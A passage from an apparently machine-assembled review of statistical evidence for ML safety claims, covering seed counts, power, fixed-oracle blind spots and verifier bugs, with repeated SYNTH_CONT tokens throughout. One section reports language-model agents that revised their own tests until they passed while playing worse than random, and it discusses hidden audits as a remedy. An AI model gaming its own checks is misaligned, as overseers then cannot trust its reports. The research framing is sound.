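4. Count the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one, and divide by 32. The result is the p-value.

If one method wins on all five seeds, only the real pattern and its mirror image qualify in step 4, so the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value an exact two-sided sign-flip test can give with five pairs, however large the wins are, so the test cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Six wins out of six give 2/64, or about 0.031.

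*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the smallest possible p-value for n pairs as 2/2ⁿ and uses eight pairs to get well below the threshold. For three pairs the minimum is 0.25, so the differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) give a p-value of 0.25 even though all three are positive. The t interval for those three seeds runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment could neither confirm a benefit nor rule out a fairly large one.

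*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, originally stated that five wins and no losses were enough for significance, and corrected the number to six after a critical review. A one-sided test would give five wins a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, but that test is valid only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results.

For Scrivens's directed improvement, the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.0625, while a t-test gives about 0.00001. Both calculations are correct. The t-test compares the size of the gains with their spread and relies on the normal distribution to interpret the result. The sign-flip test assumes only that positive and negative changes of the same size would be equally likely if there were no real gain. With five seeds, its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.0625, so this result isn't a good reason to doubt a gain that was large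 on every seed.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) sensibly lists the five values when a comparison rests on a single pair of conditions in five blocks, because no 95% interval exists for this test. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) is stricter and recommends claiming an improvement only if an interval excludes zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. Results from five seeds would almost never meet both conditions. This suits the paper's aim of discouraging claims about small gains, but it would also rule out claims about large, obvious ones.

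### How many seeds a comparison needs

Comparing two methods is harder than showing that one of them produces a gain, because both averages are uncertain and the difference between them may be small. In the best-known example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* took ten runs of the same method that differed only in random seed and split them into two groups of five. The groups differed with p = 0.0016 on a task with a simulated two-legged cheetah, but a single split doesn't show how often such false differences occur.

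In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) studied this with a different algorithm on the same task. They first compared two groups of five runs and got a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both groups used the same algorithm. They then repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often a test gave a significant difference. With five runs per group, the false alarm rate was somewhat above the intended 5% for Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and around 10% for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

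Tests with five seeds also miss many real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm that scored 3,523 and 4,905 on average over five seeds each, and a t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). If the true difference was as large as the observed one, a test with five seeds per variant had a 51% chance of missing it. Ten seeds per variant would reduce that chance to 19%, and when the team ran ten, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

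The number of seeds per method needed for a chosen power is approximately

n ≈ 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and the power. For the usual 5% level and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, so n is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies this to language models trained further with rewards. Scores in these experiments had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. The last column of the table shows how a t-test would perform with only five seeds per method.

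| True gain (points) | Seeds per method for 80% power | Chance that five seeds per method detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 29% |
| 3 | 44 | 13% |
| 2 | 99 | 9% |

A 9% chance of detection is barely better than the 5% false alarm rate. With this standard deviation, two groups of five must differ by about 7 points to be significant, so a true gain of 2 points passes the test only when the measured gain is more than three times too large. Five seeds per method are adequate for true gains of around 10 points, which they detect about 79% of the time.

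In a table caption, Verma describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the table lists that result as only suggestive and gives 16 as the required number. Verma also warns that σ must come from independent runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run and the sampling error of a test set are different quantities, and using either as σ would give a meaningless number of seeds.

Even the right σ is hard to estimate from a small pilot. Colas and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In one of their examples, an error of that size reduces the calculated number of seeds needed from 17 to 7. They recommend using at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more seeds than the formula gives.

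An alternative to running more seeds is to reduce the noise. Verma found that storing a model's weights in a compact 4-bit format reduced the standard deviation to about a third, which lowered the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Running both methods on the same seeds can help too, if seeds that suit one method also tend to suit the other. Krishnamachari's formula for this paired design is about 8 × (s/Δ)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If Δ is only 0.2 times s, this gives 200 pairs. (The caption under Krishnamachari's power curves says nearly 80, which doesn't fit the formula.)

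### When three seeds point the wrong way

Peng (2025), in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, shows how misleading a few seeds can be when the effect is small. Peng compares two ways of resampling the training data for groups of decision trees across 100 seeds, and also examines seeds 1, 25 and 50 separately to imitate the common practice of reporting three.

On the waveform dataset, the newer method increased one measure of instability by an average of 0.0078 over the three seeds, but reduced it by 0.0035 over all 100 (p = 0.014). On the ringnorm dataset, the average change was −0.047 over the three seeds and +0.004 over all 100, which is not distinguishable from zero.

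Peng's main example, a dataset of Boston house prices, is less clear than the study suggests. The newer method had a lower prediction error on seeds 1 and 50, but its error over all 100 seeds was higher by 0.21 on average (p = 0.0005). Its error on seed 25 was so much higher that the average difference over the three seeds was already +0.17. Averaging the differences over those seeds would therefore have given the right direction, although counting wins would have led to the wrong conclusion.

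The waveform result also needs some caution. Peng made 57 comparisons and found six significant results, when about three would be expected by chance alone. The Boston result is still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the waveform result isn't.

Such effects are hard to detect because they are small relative to the variation between seeds. The Boston difference was about a third of the standard deviation of the paired differences, so by Krishnamachari's formula about 70 seeds are needed to detect it. Scrivens's gain on Reacher was 54 times its standard deviation, and the same formula gives far less than one seed. More seeds would narrow the interval around the Reacher gain, but would not make it noticeably more certain that the gain exists.

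No single number of seeds is therefore right for every claim. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) makes the same point in *Memory or a Clock?* after calculating that one comparison needs 3 pairs for a gain of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. An author should choose the number of seeds based on the smallest difference that would matter and the variation between seeds. A claim that failures are rare needs a separate calculation.

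## What more seeds cannot show when the oracle is fixed

The calculations so far treat each verdict as correct. They count a controller as safe if the oracle passes it, and estimate only how often other runs would also pass. But if a deterministic oracle wrongly passes a certain kind of controller, it does so in every run that produces one, so averaging over more runs can't remove the error.

### The shared blind spot

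Some systems may be unsafe and still get the verdict "safe". Together they form the oracle's blind spot, B.

A new seed can change which systems the experiment produces, but it doesn't change B. As the number of seeds grows, the share of "safe" verdicts settles at

P(verdict is "safe") = P(system is safe) + P(system is in B) − P(system is safe but rejected).

Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the left side. But the experiment records only verdicts, so its data cannot be used to separate the three terms on the right.

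This also limits the earlier calculation, in which five clean runs raised belief in "never fails" from 50% to 86%. That calculation covered only failures the oracle would detect. If the alternative is that the gate accepts unsafe changes, but only ones in B, then a clean record is certain under both hypotheses, and a reader who starts at 50% stays there however many seeds are run.

Suppose a warehouse robot can't detect glass doors, which appear on 1% of the routes it will drive. A researcher draws 100 routes at random and uses the same list for every test. The chance that no route on the list has a glass door is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the oracle passes the controller on all 100 routes. Four more controllers trained under new seeds also pass, even though none of them can detect glass doors, because the list still contains none.

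| Seeds | Chance of missing the hazard, same 100 routes | Chance of missing the hazard, 100 new routes per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 5 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 37% | less than one in a trillion |

The five seeds give 500 clean simulations, but they all use the same 100 routes, so the sample for a claim about new routes is still 100. With 100 clean routes, the upper limit on the share of dangerous routes is about 3%, however many controllers drive them. This calculation assumes the routes are a random sample, so it doesn't apply if the researcher picked them by hand.

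### Seeds and maps in one formula

Many tests report an average score instead of a single verdict. A fixed list of scenarios then limits how precise the average can be. Suppose an experiment trains a system under n_s seeds, tests each one on n_m scenarios, and repeats each test n_r times. The variance of the average score, as an estimate for new scenarios, is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_scenario/n_m + σ²_interaction/(n_s × n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s × n_m × n_r).

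The first term comes from differences between training seeds, and the second comes from scenarios that are harder for every system. The interaction term covers scenarios that are hard for one seed and easy for another, and the noise term covers differences in results when the same system repeats the same scenario. More seeds shrink every term except the second.

Reveron-Fonseca measured all four in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds. An agent sees only a small area in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network under 30 seeds each, tested every trained network on the same 64 maps, and repeated the tests three times with new random choices of action. One kind was a simple network without memory, so it chose each move from its current view alone.

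| Source of variation (network without memory) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1% |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% |
| Interaction of seed and map | 0.0184 | 8% |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 54% |

With five seeds, 64 maps and one test on each, the formula gives

0.0032/5 + 0.0911/64 + 0.0184/320 + 0.1313/320 = 0.00253.

The square root is 0.050, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±9.9 percentage points. With unlimited seeds, only the map term remains, and the margin is still ±7.4 points.

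| Seeds | Margin for these 64 maps (points) | Margin for new maps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±14.6 | ±16.4 |
| 5 | ±6.5 | ±9.9 |
| 10 | ±4.6 | ±8.7 |
| 30 | ±2.7 | ±7.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±7.4 |

These margins treat the four variances as known, so they are slightly too narrow. Testing five seeds on 256 maps would give a margin of ±6.5 points for new maps, which is narrower than the margin from unlimited seeds on 64 maps. A margin of ±5 points requires at least 140 maps for this network. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that claims about new maps require "more test maps, not more seeds".

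The spread between seeds doesn't show the map term. Every seed uses the same hard maps, so the scores may be close together but all too low or all too high.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. Runs that share a fixed component give correlated results, so the design effect that made 2,500 clustered checks equivalent to only about 96 independent ones also applies to whole runs. Adding runs can't reduce the variance of their average below ρ times the variance of a single run, where ρ is the average correlation between runs.

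Bouthillier and colleagues tested this on five learning tasks, averaging up to 100 runs at a time. They tuned the training settings once and reused them for every run. When they varied only the networks' starting values, which a new seed often changes, the average was never more accurate than an average of about two fully independent runs. When they varied everything except the tuning, an average of 100 runs was as accurate as one of up to 100 independent runs on some tasks, but only as accurate as one of about two on the worst task.

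Bouthillier and colleagues also found that redrawing the data produced the most variance, usually more than twice as much as changing the starting values. They accept that researchers use fixed test sets to compare methods on the same examples, but point out that the real interest is in the wider population those examples came from.

### Ten prompts and fifty

The language model experiment in Scrivens shows how much can depend on the oracle. The clean run described earlier used an oracle with ten adversarial prompts. Scrivens then repeated the experiment with an oracle of 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack.

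| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps accepted by the gate | 158 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Oracle checks | 42 | 49 |
| Rejections by the oracle | 0 | 20 |
| Final model | safe (1.0) | not safe (0.98) |

If five seeds had each produced 42 clean checks with the ten-prompt oracle, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 1.4%, but the 50-prompt oracle rejected 41% of the models it checked.

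Scrivens describes the 20 rejections as violations "invisible to the simpler check". That is plausible but untested, because the two oracles checked models from separate training runs, and nobody gave the rejected models the original ten prompts. The larger oracle is also stricter. It apparently requires a perfect score, since it failed the final model at 0.98, which would be 49 prompts out of 50. If that model failed only one prompt, ten prompts picked at random from the 50 would miss the problem 80% of the time, and a fixed list of ten that left out that prompt would always miss it.

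Scrivens argues that the gate's mechanism doesn't depend on the oracle, because the gate accepted a similar share of steps in both runs. This is true in a narrow sense. The gate doesn't use the model's answers, so changing the oracle should have little effect on the acceptance rate. But Scrivens also calls the guarantee of zero false acceptances "oracle-invariant", which can mislead. The guarantee starts from a model that the oracle has passed and a safety margin that the oracle has measured, so zero violations means only that there were none this oracle can detect.

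The oracle doesn't seem to have checked any of the accepted steps. In both runs, the accepted steps and the oracle checks add up to exactly 200, and Scrivens counts 7,550 prompt evaluations as saved, which is 151 accepted steps times 50 prompts. If so, the 42 clean checks would all be of steps that the gate had not accepted. The evidence that accepted steps were safe would be the geometric argument, which uses an estimated L, rather than any test of those steps.

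### Fitting the system to the list

A fixed list causes another problem when researchers use it to choose between systems. Suppose 1,000 controllers each have an independent 90% chance of passing any scenario, and a researcher keeps the one that passes the most of 100 fixed scenarios. There is an 86% chance that the winner passes at least 98 of them by luck alone. It would pass about 90% of new scenarios.

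Repeating the search under new seeds wouldn't expose the error. Each seed would produce another 1,000 controllers and another lucky winner. All five winners would almost certainly score between 97 and 100, so the results would look consistent even though all the scores were too high.

Scrivens's starting controller came from a search of this kind. It had the widest margin of 5,000 random networks on the 100 scenarios. The margin is valid for those scenarios, but the controller would probably pass closer to the obstacles in new ones.

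Self-improving systems can fit a test more closely because they also use earlier results to decide what to try next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* separates three ways such a system can adopt a change that isn't a real improvement. It may pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round, or run so many rounds that some test passes a bad change by chance. Standard corrections handle both. The third way is through reusing the test data. When earlier scores shape later candidates, those candidates depend on the data, and ordinary statistical tests no longer apply.

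In its experiments, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types. The search lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 or 10,000 test examples throughout. Each adopted change was then checked on 50,000 separate examples not used in the search. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were not real improvements.

The paper's own method, REUSE, made no false adoptions. It hides the scores and returns only the decision, but even a bare "accept" or "reject" reveals something about the test data, so it also allows for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. After t − 1 rounds with K candidates each and p adopted changes, the number of possible sequences is

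C(t − 1, p) × K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p rounds led to a change. REUSE divides its error allowance among all of them. With eight candidates per round and a total allowance of 5%, each candidate in the first round gets an allowance of about 0.0016. By round 100, after ten adopted changes, the figure is about 3 × 10⁻³¹. This sounds prohibitive, but the smallest improvement that the method can reliably detect only about triples, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm.

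Fixed test sets have held up better in practice than theory might suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that repeated use could cause unintended overfitting, for example because researchers publish the methods that happened to score well. But *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that studies of ImageNet, a large image collection, and of the competition site Kaggle found less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy fell noticeably on new test sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones.

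This is good evidence that a method with a better average score on a reused test is usually better. It's less reassuring for safety, because a better average on the listed hazards doesn't show how the system handles a hazard missing from the list.

### The advantages of a fixed oracle

Determinism still has benefits, and the first is exact reproduction. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated three pilot seeds for both kinds of network, all six runs ended with the same weights as before, to the last bit. Any difference would have pointed to a bug or an uncontrolled source of randomness. If the oracle had varied from call to call, an outsider couldn't easily have told a mistake from chance.

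The second benefit is fairer comparison. If two methods face the same maps, subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty that the maps have in common. Estimating the gap between the two kinds of network in XLand-MiniGrid with a margin of ±5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed maps but 178 for new maps, because some maps favour one kind of network over the other.

The third benefit matters most for Scrivens's argument. If a claim covers only the operating domain, and the oracle simulates every scenario in it correctly, the blind spot is empty. A computer can completely check a finite statement such as "This controller avoids the obstacles in these 100 scenarios", without sampling or an error rate.

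It isn't clear that Scrivens's oracle does this. The operating domain has 100 pairs of start and target positions, but Scrivens mentions only 15 trajectories when describing the oracle and doesn't explain how they cover the 100 pairs. If each check uses a fixed 15 of the 100, a controller that crashes in exactly one scenario has an 85% chance of passing, and one that crashes in five has a 44% chance. Simulating all 100 would close this gap and take under three seconds per controller at the reported speed.

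An exhaustive oracle can also use a poor definition of safety. In the Reacher experiment without obstacles, Scrivens counts a controller as safe if its average reward over ten episodes is at least −20. A controller with nine episodes at −10 and one disastrous episode at −100 averages −19, so it counts as safe.

### Reaching the blind spot

The simplest remedy is to let each seed draw new scenarios as well. The results stay reproducible because anyone who knows the scenario seed can rebuild the list exactly, and comparisons stay fair as long as both methods face the same new list. In Scrivens's robot experiment, testing one controller on 10,000 new scenarios would take less than five minutes. If it avoided the obstacles in all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for scenarios of that kind would be 0.03%.

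New scenarios lose their value once people make choices based on the results. Reveron-Fonseca therefore kept a sealed panel of 64 maps that matched none of the study's other maps. Before opening the panel, Reveron-Fonseca fixed the analysis and recorded its digital fingerprint. The software blocked reopening the panel with a different analysis.

Results on the sealed panel answered the study's main question, whether the other kind of network did better because it had a memory. When a network of similar size without a memory could see how many steps had passed, it came within 3.3 points of the one with a memory. On the maps used during development, the gap was 4.9 points. The two panels gave similar results, so reusing the development maps had apparently done little harm here. After the sealed panel had been opened, Reveron-Fonseca tested two more networks on it and labelled those results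 exploratory.

Few random scenarios contain a rare hazard, so a deliberate search may find it sooner. For the robot, a program could start from any scenario, shift the start and target slightly, keep the shift if the robot passes closer to an obstacle, and repeat until the robot crashes or no shift helps. One crash would refute a safety claim about the whole square area. Finding no crash would prove much less, since strong searches missed the violations that Zhou and colleagues had planted in their networks.

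New scenarios and searches still depend on the same simulator and the same definition of "unsafe". Finding errors in those requires an independent oracle, one unlikely to make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, used such a check on programs that demonstrate software security flaws. Each program came with its own test of whether the attack had worked. Chen reran the attacks on repaired versions of the software, where they should have failed, and 20 of 30 still reported success. In another check, 7 of 19 reported success on harmless input.

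Overall, the built-in tests recognised 60% of the real successes and 45% of the failures. This is only slightly better than chance, since reporting success at random 60% of the time would recognise 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Nearly all the cases came from a single benchmark, and Chen mostly checked cases already reported as successes, so the figures may not apply to built-in tests in general. But rerunning the attacks on the original software, with any number of seeds, would not have exposed the false reports.

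### Agents that write their own tests

An oracle is least independent when the system under test can edit it. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised both its program and the tests it used to judge the program. The team measured the real scores separately, under slightly altered game conditions that the models couldn't see.

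In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than random. GPT-5.5's final program for the game Seaquest, for example, got a perfect score on the model's own tests but scored zero in the real game, where random play averages 68.

Stricter rules for the models' own tests didn't reliably help. One rule was that the tests could only get harder, and another was that each program had to beat a trivial opponent. On the game Breakout, each rule led to worse results than no rule for four of the six models tested.

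Guo and colleagues give a general limit that also applies to a fixed oracle. Let α be the probability that a gate rejects a good change and β the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad changes give to any observable result. If bad changes produce the same evidence as good ones, TV is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. For systems in an oracle's blind spot, the verdicts are the same as for safe systems, so TV stays at zero however many seeds supply them.

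The remedy was a hidden audit, which compares each new program with the current one on games that the model can't see. The model learns only whether the audit accepted its change. On Breakout, the audit improved the average final score for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. Revealing the audit's scores lowered the results for five of the six. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, but its size is very uncertain because each model had only three seeds and the higher figure has a half-range of 26 points.

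The advantage of an outside audit may also be smaller than it appears in the main results. When Guo and colleagues gave every method the same number of attempts, programs averaged 7.7 points without protection and 15.4 with the audit. A gate that restored the old program whenever a new one failed the model's own tests averaged 13.9. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to restore the old program, at least in this smaller comparison of four models.

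The hidden audit was a finite sample of games. In one Breakout run, a change passed the audit and raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the program's real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

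## When the verified claim rests on a proof

Clean runs can only lower the upper limit on a failure rate, but a valid proof with true premises shows that there are no failures to find. Scrivens writes in the theory paper that a sound gate has a δ of zero "by construction, not by learning". Repeated runs can still test the premises, the code and the gate's usefulness. For the Lipschitz ball, the division of labour looks like this:

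| Part of the claim | What settles it | What more seeds can add |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Reading the proof | Nothing |
| The margin m is right | Simulating every scenario in the operating domain | Nothing, unless the controller changes |
| L is large enough | A mathematical derivation | More chances to find a change that refutes it |
| The program applies the test correctly | Reading and testing the code | A chance to expose a bug |
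| The gate accepts enough useful changes | Measurement | A better estimate of the acceptance rate or gain |

Only measurement can show whether the gate is useful, so repeating the improvement experiments under five seeds made sense regardless of the safety claim.

### Why a sampled maximum is too low

For ball construction, Scrivens got L = 44.57 by multiplying the largest sampled ratio of path shift to parameter change by 2.5. No sampled ratio can exceed the true maximum, and the largest one is usually below it. The factor of 2.5 is meant to cover the difference, but we can't tell from the sample whether it does.

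To see how large the shortfall can be, take a simplified case in which the robot's path responds to changes along only one direction in the 240-dimensional parameter space. A change in any other direction shifts the path by the true L times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In 240 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/√240, or 0.065. Among 250 random changes, the number Scrivens used, the largest cosine is typically about 0.19. Multiplying by 2.5 gives an estimate of 48% of the true L, so the ball would be about twice as large as it should be.

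Pooling the samples from five seeds would raise the estimate to about 55%. The estimate would reach 100% only if at least one sample had a cosine of 0.4, which happens for about one random direction in nine billion.

The real robot is probably less extreme. If its path responds to many directions, random samples come much closer to the maximum. If it responds equally to all of them, one sample is enough. Scrivens also tried 50 changes to single parameters, which would help if a few parameters dominate. But we can't tell from the sampled ratios alone which case applies.

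### Derived bounds and the radius they allow

A derived bound avoids sampling by limiting how fast a difference can grow. One of the bounds in the study is

‖u(θ + Δθ) − u(θ)‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ × exp(‖W_rec‖ × T) × T × ‖Δθ‖,

where u is the network's output, T is the length of the run, and W_out and W_rec are the network's output and internal feedback weights. The exponential allows for the worst case, in which every small difference keeps growing until the run ends. For a robot controller with 240 parameters, this method gives L = 3,227. A second method, which follows the controller's actual trajectory, gives 112.

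With the margin from ball construction, L = 112 gives a radius of 0.3260/112 = 0.0029, compared with the 0.0073 that Scrivens used. A typical proposal in that experiment was 0.0051 long, so a gate with the smaller radius would almost certainly have rejected all 500 proposals instead of accepting all of them. With L = 3,227, the radius would be 0.0001.

This comparison is approximate because the study uses different controllers in different experiments. Scrivens describes 112 as 13 times too cautious, which implies a comparison value of about 8.6. The largest sampled ratio in the ball construction was 17.8, so the controller used there seems more sensitive, and its derived radius may be smaller than 0.0029.

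The tests on networks of different sizes give both kinds of L for the same controller:

| Parameters | Estimated L | Derived L | Radius from the estimate | Radius from the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

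The estimates hardly change with network size, while the derived bound grows more than a hundredfold. For the largest network, the derived radius is 769 times smaller than the estimated one.

Scrivens claims an unconditional δ of zero for these networks based on the derived bounds. But the study's recommended step sizes match the estimated radii rather than the derived ones. For the largest network, the recommended step is 0.00018 per parameter, which gives a typical length of 0.00018 × √17,408 = 0.024. A step that fits the derived ball would be about 0.0000002 per parameter. Ball construction and all three chaining experiments also use estimates. So at least four of the five repeated experiments took place in balls larger than those the theorem covers.

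A system could still improve inside the smaller balls by chaining more of them. For the 240-parameter controller in the table, covering the same distance would take about 13 times as many links, each with its own call to the oracle.

The study's appendix also omits two steps that the derivations need. First, the formula above limits the change in the network's output, but the proof for the ball needs a limit on the change in the robot's path. Second, the trajectory method calculates how the path responds to tiny changes around the original parameters, so covering the whole ball also requires a limit on how much that response can vary inside it.

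Scrivens's figures for four networks of a simpler design are also worth checking. The derived bound is 45.7 for each network, but the estimates for two of them are 60.0 and 63.7, and an upper bound can't be lower than an observed ratio. The estimates probably already include the factor of 2.5, which would make the observed ratios about 24 and 25, but the study doesn't confirm this. The identical bounds are also odd, because the four networks have different weights.

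### The language model's missing distance

The zero δ for the language model depends on an estimated L. The theory paper reports a similar conditional result on GPT-2, a small, older model, where the gate accepted 35% of the safe changes. Scrivens also proves in that paper that finite constants exist for models of this type, but calculating useful ones for a large model remains an open problem.

The margin may be a more basic obstacle. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Scrivens divides a margin of 1.0 by 90.59 to get a radius of 0.0110. This margin appears to be the oracle's score, since the final model in the 50-prompt run has a margin of 0.98. With ten prompts, the score can only move in steps of 0.1. It may stay at 1.0 through many changes to the model and then drop to 0.9 when one answer becomes unsafe, however small the last change was. No finite L can limit such a jump, so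 the proof needs a margin that shrinks smoothly as the model approaches an unsafe answer, which running the experiment under five seeds wouldn't provide.

### What a false acceptance says about the premises

The false acceptances on Reacher with obstacles can't be put down to a normal error rate, as a classifier's could, because a valid L and a correct margin allow none. Several things could have gone wrong:

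- **L was too small.** The samples may have missed a steep direction. The chaining program steps in whichever direction raises the score, so it can keep returning to a direction that random sampling rarely comes near.
- **The margin was too large.** The program may have measured it on fewer episodes than the oracle used, or skipped the moment when the arm came closest to an obstacle.
- **The margin and the oracle used different definitions of safety.** The original Reacher oracle rejects controllers with low rewards. If that rule still applied after Scrivens added obstacles, a controller could fail it without touching anything.
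- **The code had a bug.** It might, for instance, have measured distances from the previous ball's centre.

The large drop in the estimated L during the printed chain makes the first explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

A few simulations could narrow down the cause. For each falsely accepted controller, Scrivens could measure how far its path is from the path of the ball's centre and divide by the distance between their parameters. If the result exceeds the L that the gate used, L was too small. Otherwise, Scrivens could measure the centre's margin again on exactly the episodes that the oracle uses. The study does not report either check.

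If L is the cause, that would also weaken the clean results, because the other chaining experiments estimate L the same way. A clean run doesn't show that the premises hold. On Reacher without obstacles, for example, the margins were large, so the gate could have used a badly underestimated L without ever accepting an unsafe controller.

### A bug that five seeds reproduced

Even with true premises, a proof gives no protection if the program gets the calculation wrong. Such errors are hard to spot in neural network verifiers, because when nobody can find a counterexample to a difficult case declared verified, the verdict may be right or the counterexample may just be hard to find. At the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported success on every case in one set of networks, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

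With SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by training 26 small networks to make mistakes at known points. For each network, they picked ten inputs and, close to each one, a point where the network should give the wrong answer. They trained the network to get that point wrong by only a small margin, because attacks find large-margin mistakes more easily. They also trained it to resist attacks everywhere else, using attacks from the latest 300 rounds so that it would not forget earlier ones.

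They then searched for the planted mistakes with strong versions of two standard attacks, one of which made 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded every case where an attack succeeded or the planted mistake was not present, which left 206 of the original 260. A verifier that returns "verified" for any of these 206 is wrong.

| Verifier | Networks with false "verified" results |
|---|---|
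| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with a different activation function, and both vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None (it does not support the transformers) |
| PyRAT | None (it does not support the transformers) |

Zhou and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Le and Cao's experiments, under five seeds. On one pooling network, one of its settings falsely verified 100% of the planted cases under every seed. Another falsely verified 75% under every seed and timed out on the rest. (There seems to be a labelling error, because the main results list no hidden counterexamples for the network named in the appendix.) Repeating the verification under five seeds would therefore not have revealed these errors.

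The seed did affect the search for counterexamples, which α,β-CROWN runs from random starting points before attempting a proof. On a second pooling network, the search found between 55.6% and 66.7% of them, depending on the seed. But the bug was in the calculation of bounds, which gave the same wrong result each time.

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing small patches with their averages. The kernel size is the width of a patch, and the stride is how far the patch moves each time. In a row of five pixels, a kernel of three and a stride of one give three overlapping averages, while a stride of three gives only one. The library auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the kernel size and stride were always equal, so it produced wrong bounds without warning when they differed.

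NeuralSAT uses the same library, so it made the same mistake, and agreement between the two verifiers would have looked like independent confirmation. Marabou found some of the counterexamples planted in pooling networks, though not necessarily in the two networks that the other verifiers got wrong. After Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases, the library's developers fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimisation program.

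Planting a counterexample tests a verifier against a known answer, while repeating its run only checks whether its results agree with each other. In this study, different seeds were useful for testing whether the planting method works reliably. Over five training seeds, the method hid 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 counterexamples out of 10 in one kind of network, and between 8 and 10 in another.

Passing SoundnessBench doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. SoundnessBench tested two verifiers, deliberately broken so that they shrank their bounds, on four of its networks. The benchmark caught the fault only once the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier, so a real bug with a milder effect could go unnoticed.

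### When one success is enough

Changing the seed plays a different role in program verification. Tools such as Dafny translate a program and its specification into logical formulas, called queries, and pass them to an SMT solver. The solver looks for a case where the program violates its specification. If it shows that no such case exists, it has proved that the program meets the specification. If it runs out of time or returns "unknown", the result is inconclusive.

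If a sound solver finds a proof under one seed and times out under four others, the property is proved. The four timeouts show that the proof is hard to find, but they are not evidence that it is wrong. By contrast, one false acceptance refutes the claim that a safety gate makes none, no matter how many other seeds produce no false acceptances.

In *On Symmetry and Quantification*, Goel and Sakallah (2021) present IC3PO, a program that proves the safety of protocols for networks of computers. They tested it on 29 protocols with ten solver seeds each. It proved one consensus protocol in only two of the ten runs, and they counted that protocol as solved. An older tool, fol-ic3, proved 23 protocols with a single seed and 25 when a proof under any of the ten seeds counted. It proved one of those 25 in only two runs, though each took just three seconds.

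Counting the best seed is legitimate here because a valid proof is valid however many attempts came before it, though doing the same with an average score would inflate it. Counting the best seed would still mislead someone who wants to know how the tool usually performs, since a user who runs IC3PO once on that consensus protocol should expect it to fail.

Programmers care about this because a fragile proof can break when they make a harmless edit. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often that could happen. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind SoundnessBench.) They collected 17,043 queries from six verified software projects and altered each one in three ways that leave its meaning unchanged:

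1. They shuffled the order of its statements.
2. They renamed its variables and other symbols.
3. They changed the solver's random seed.

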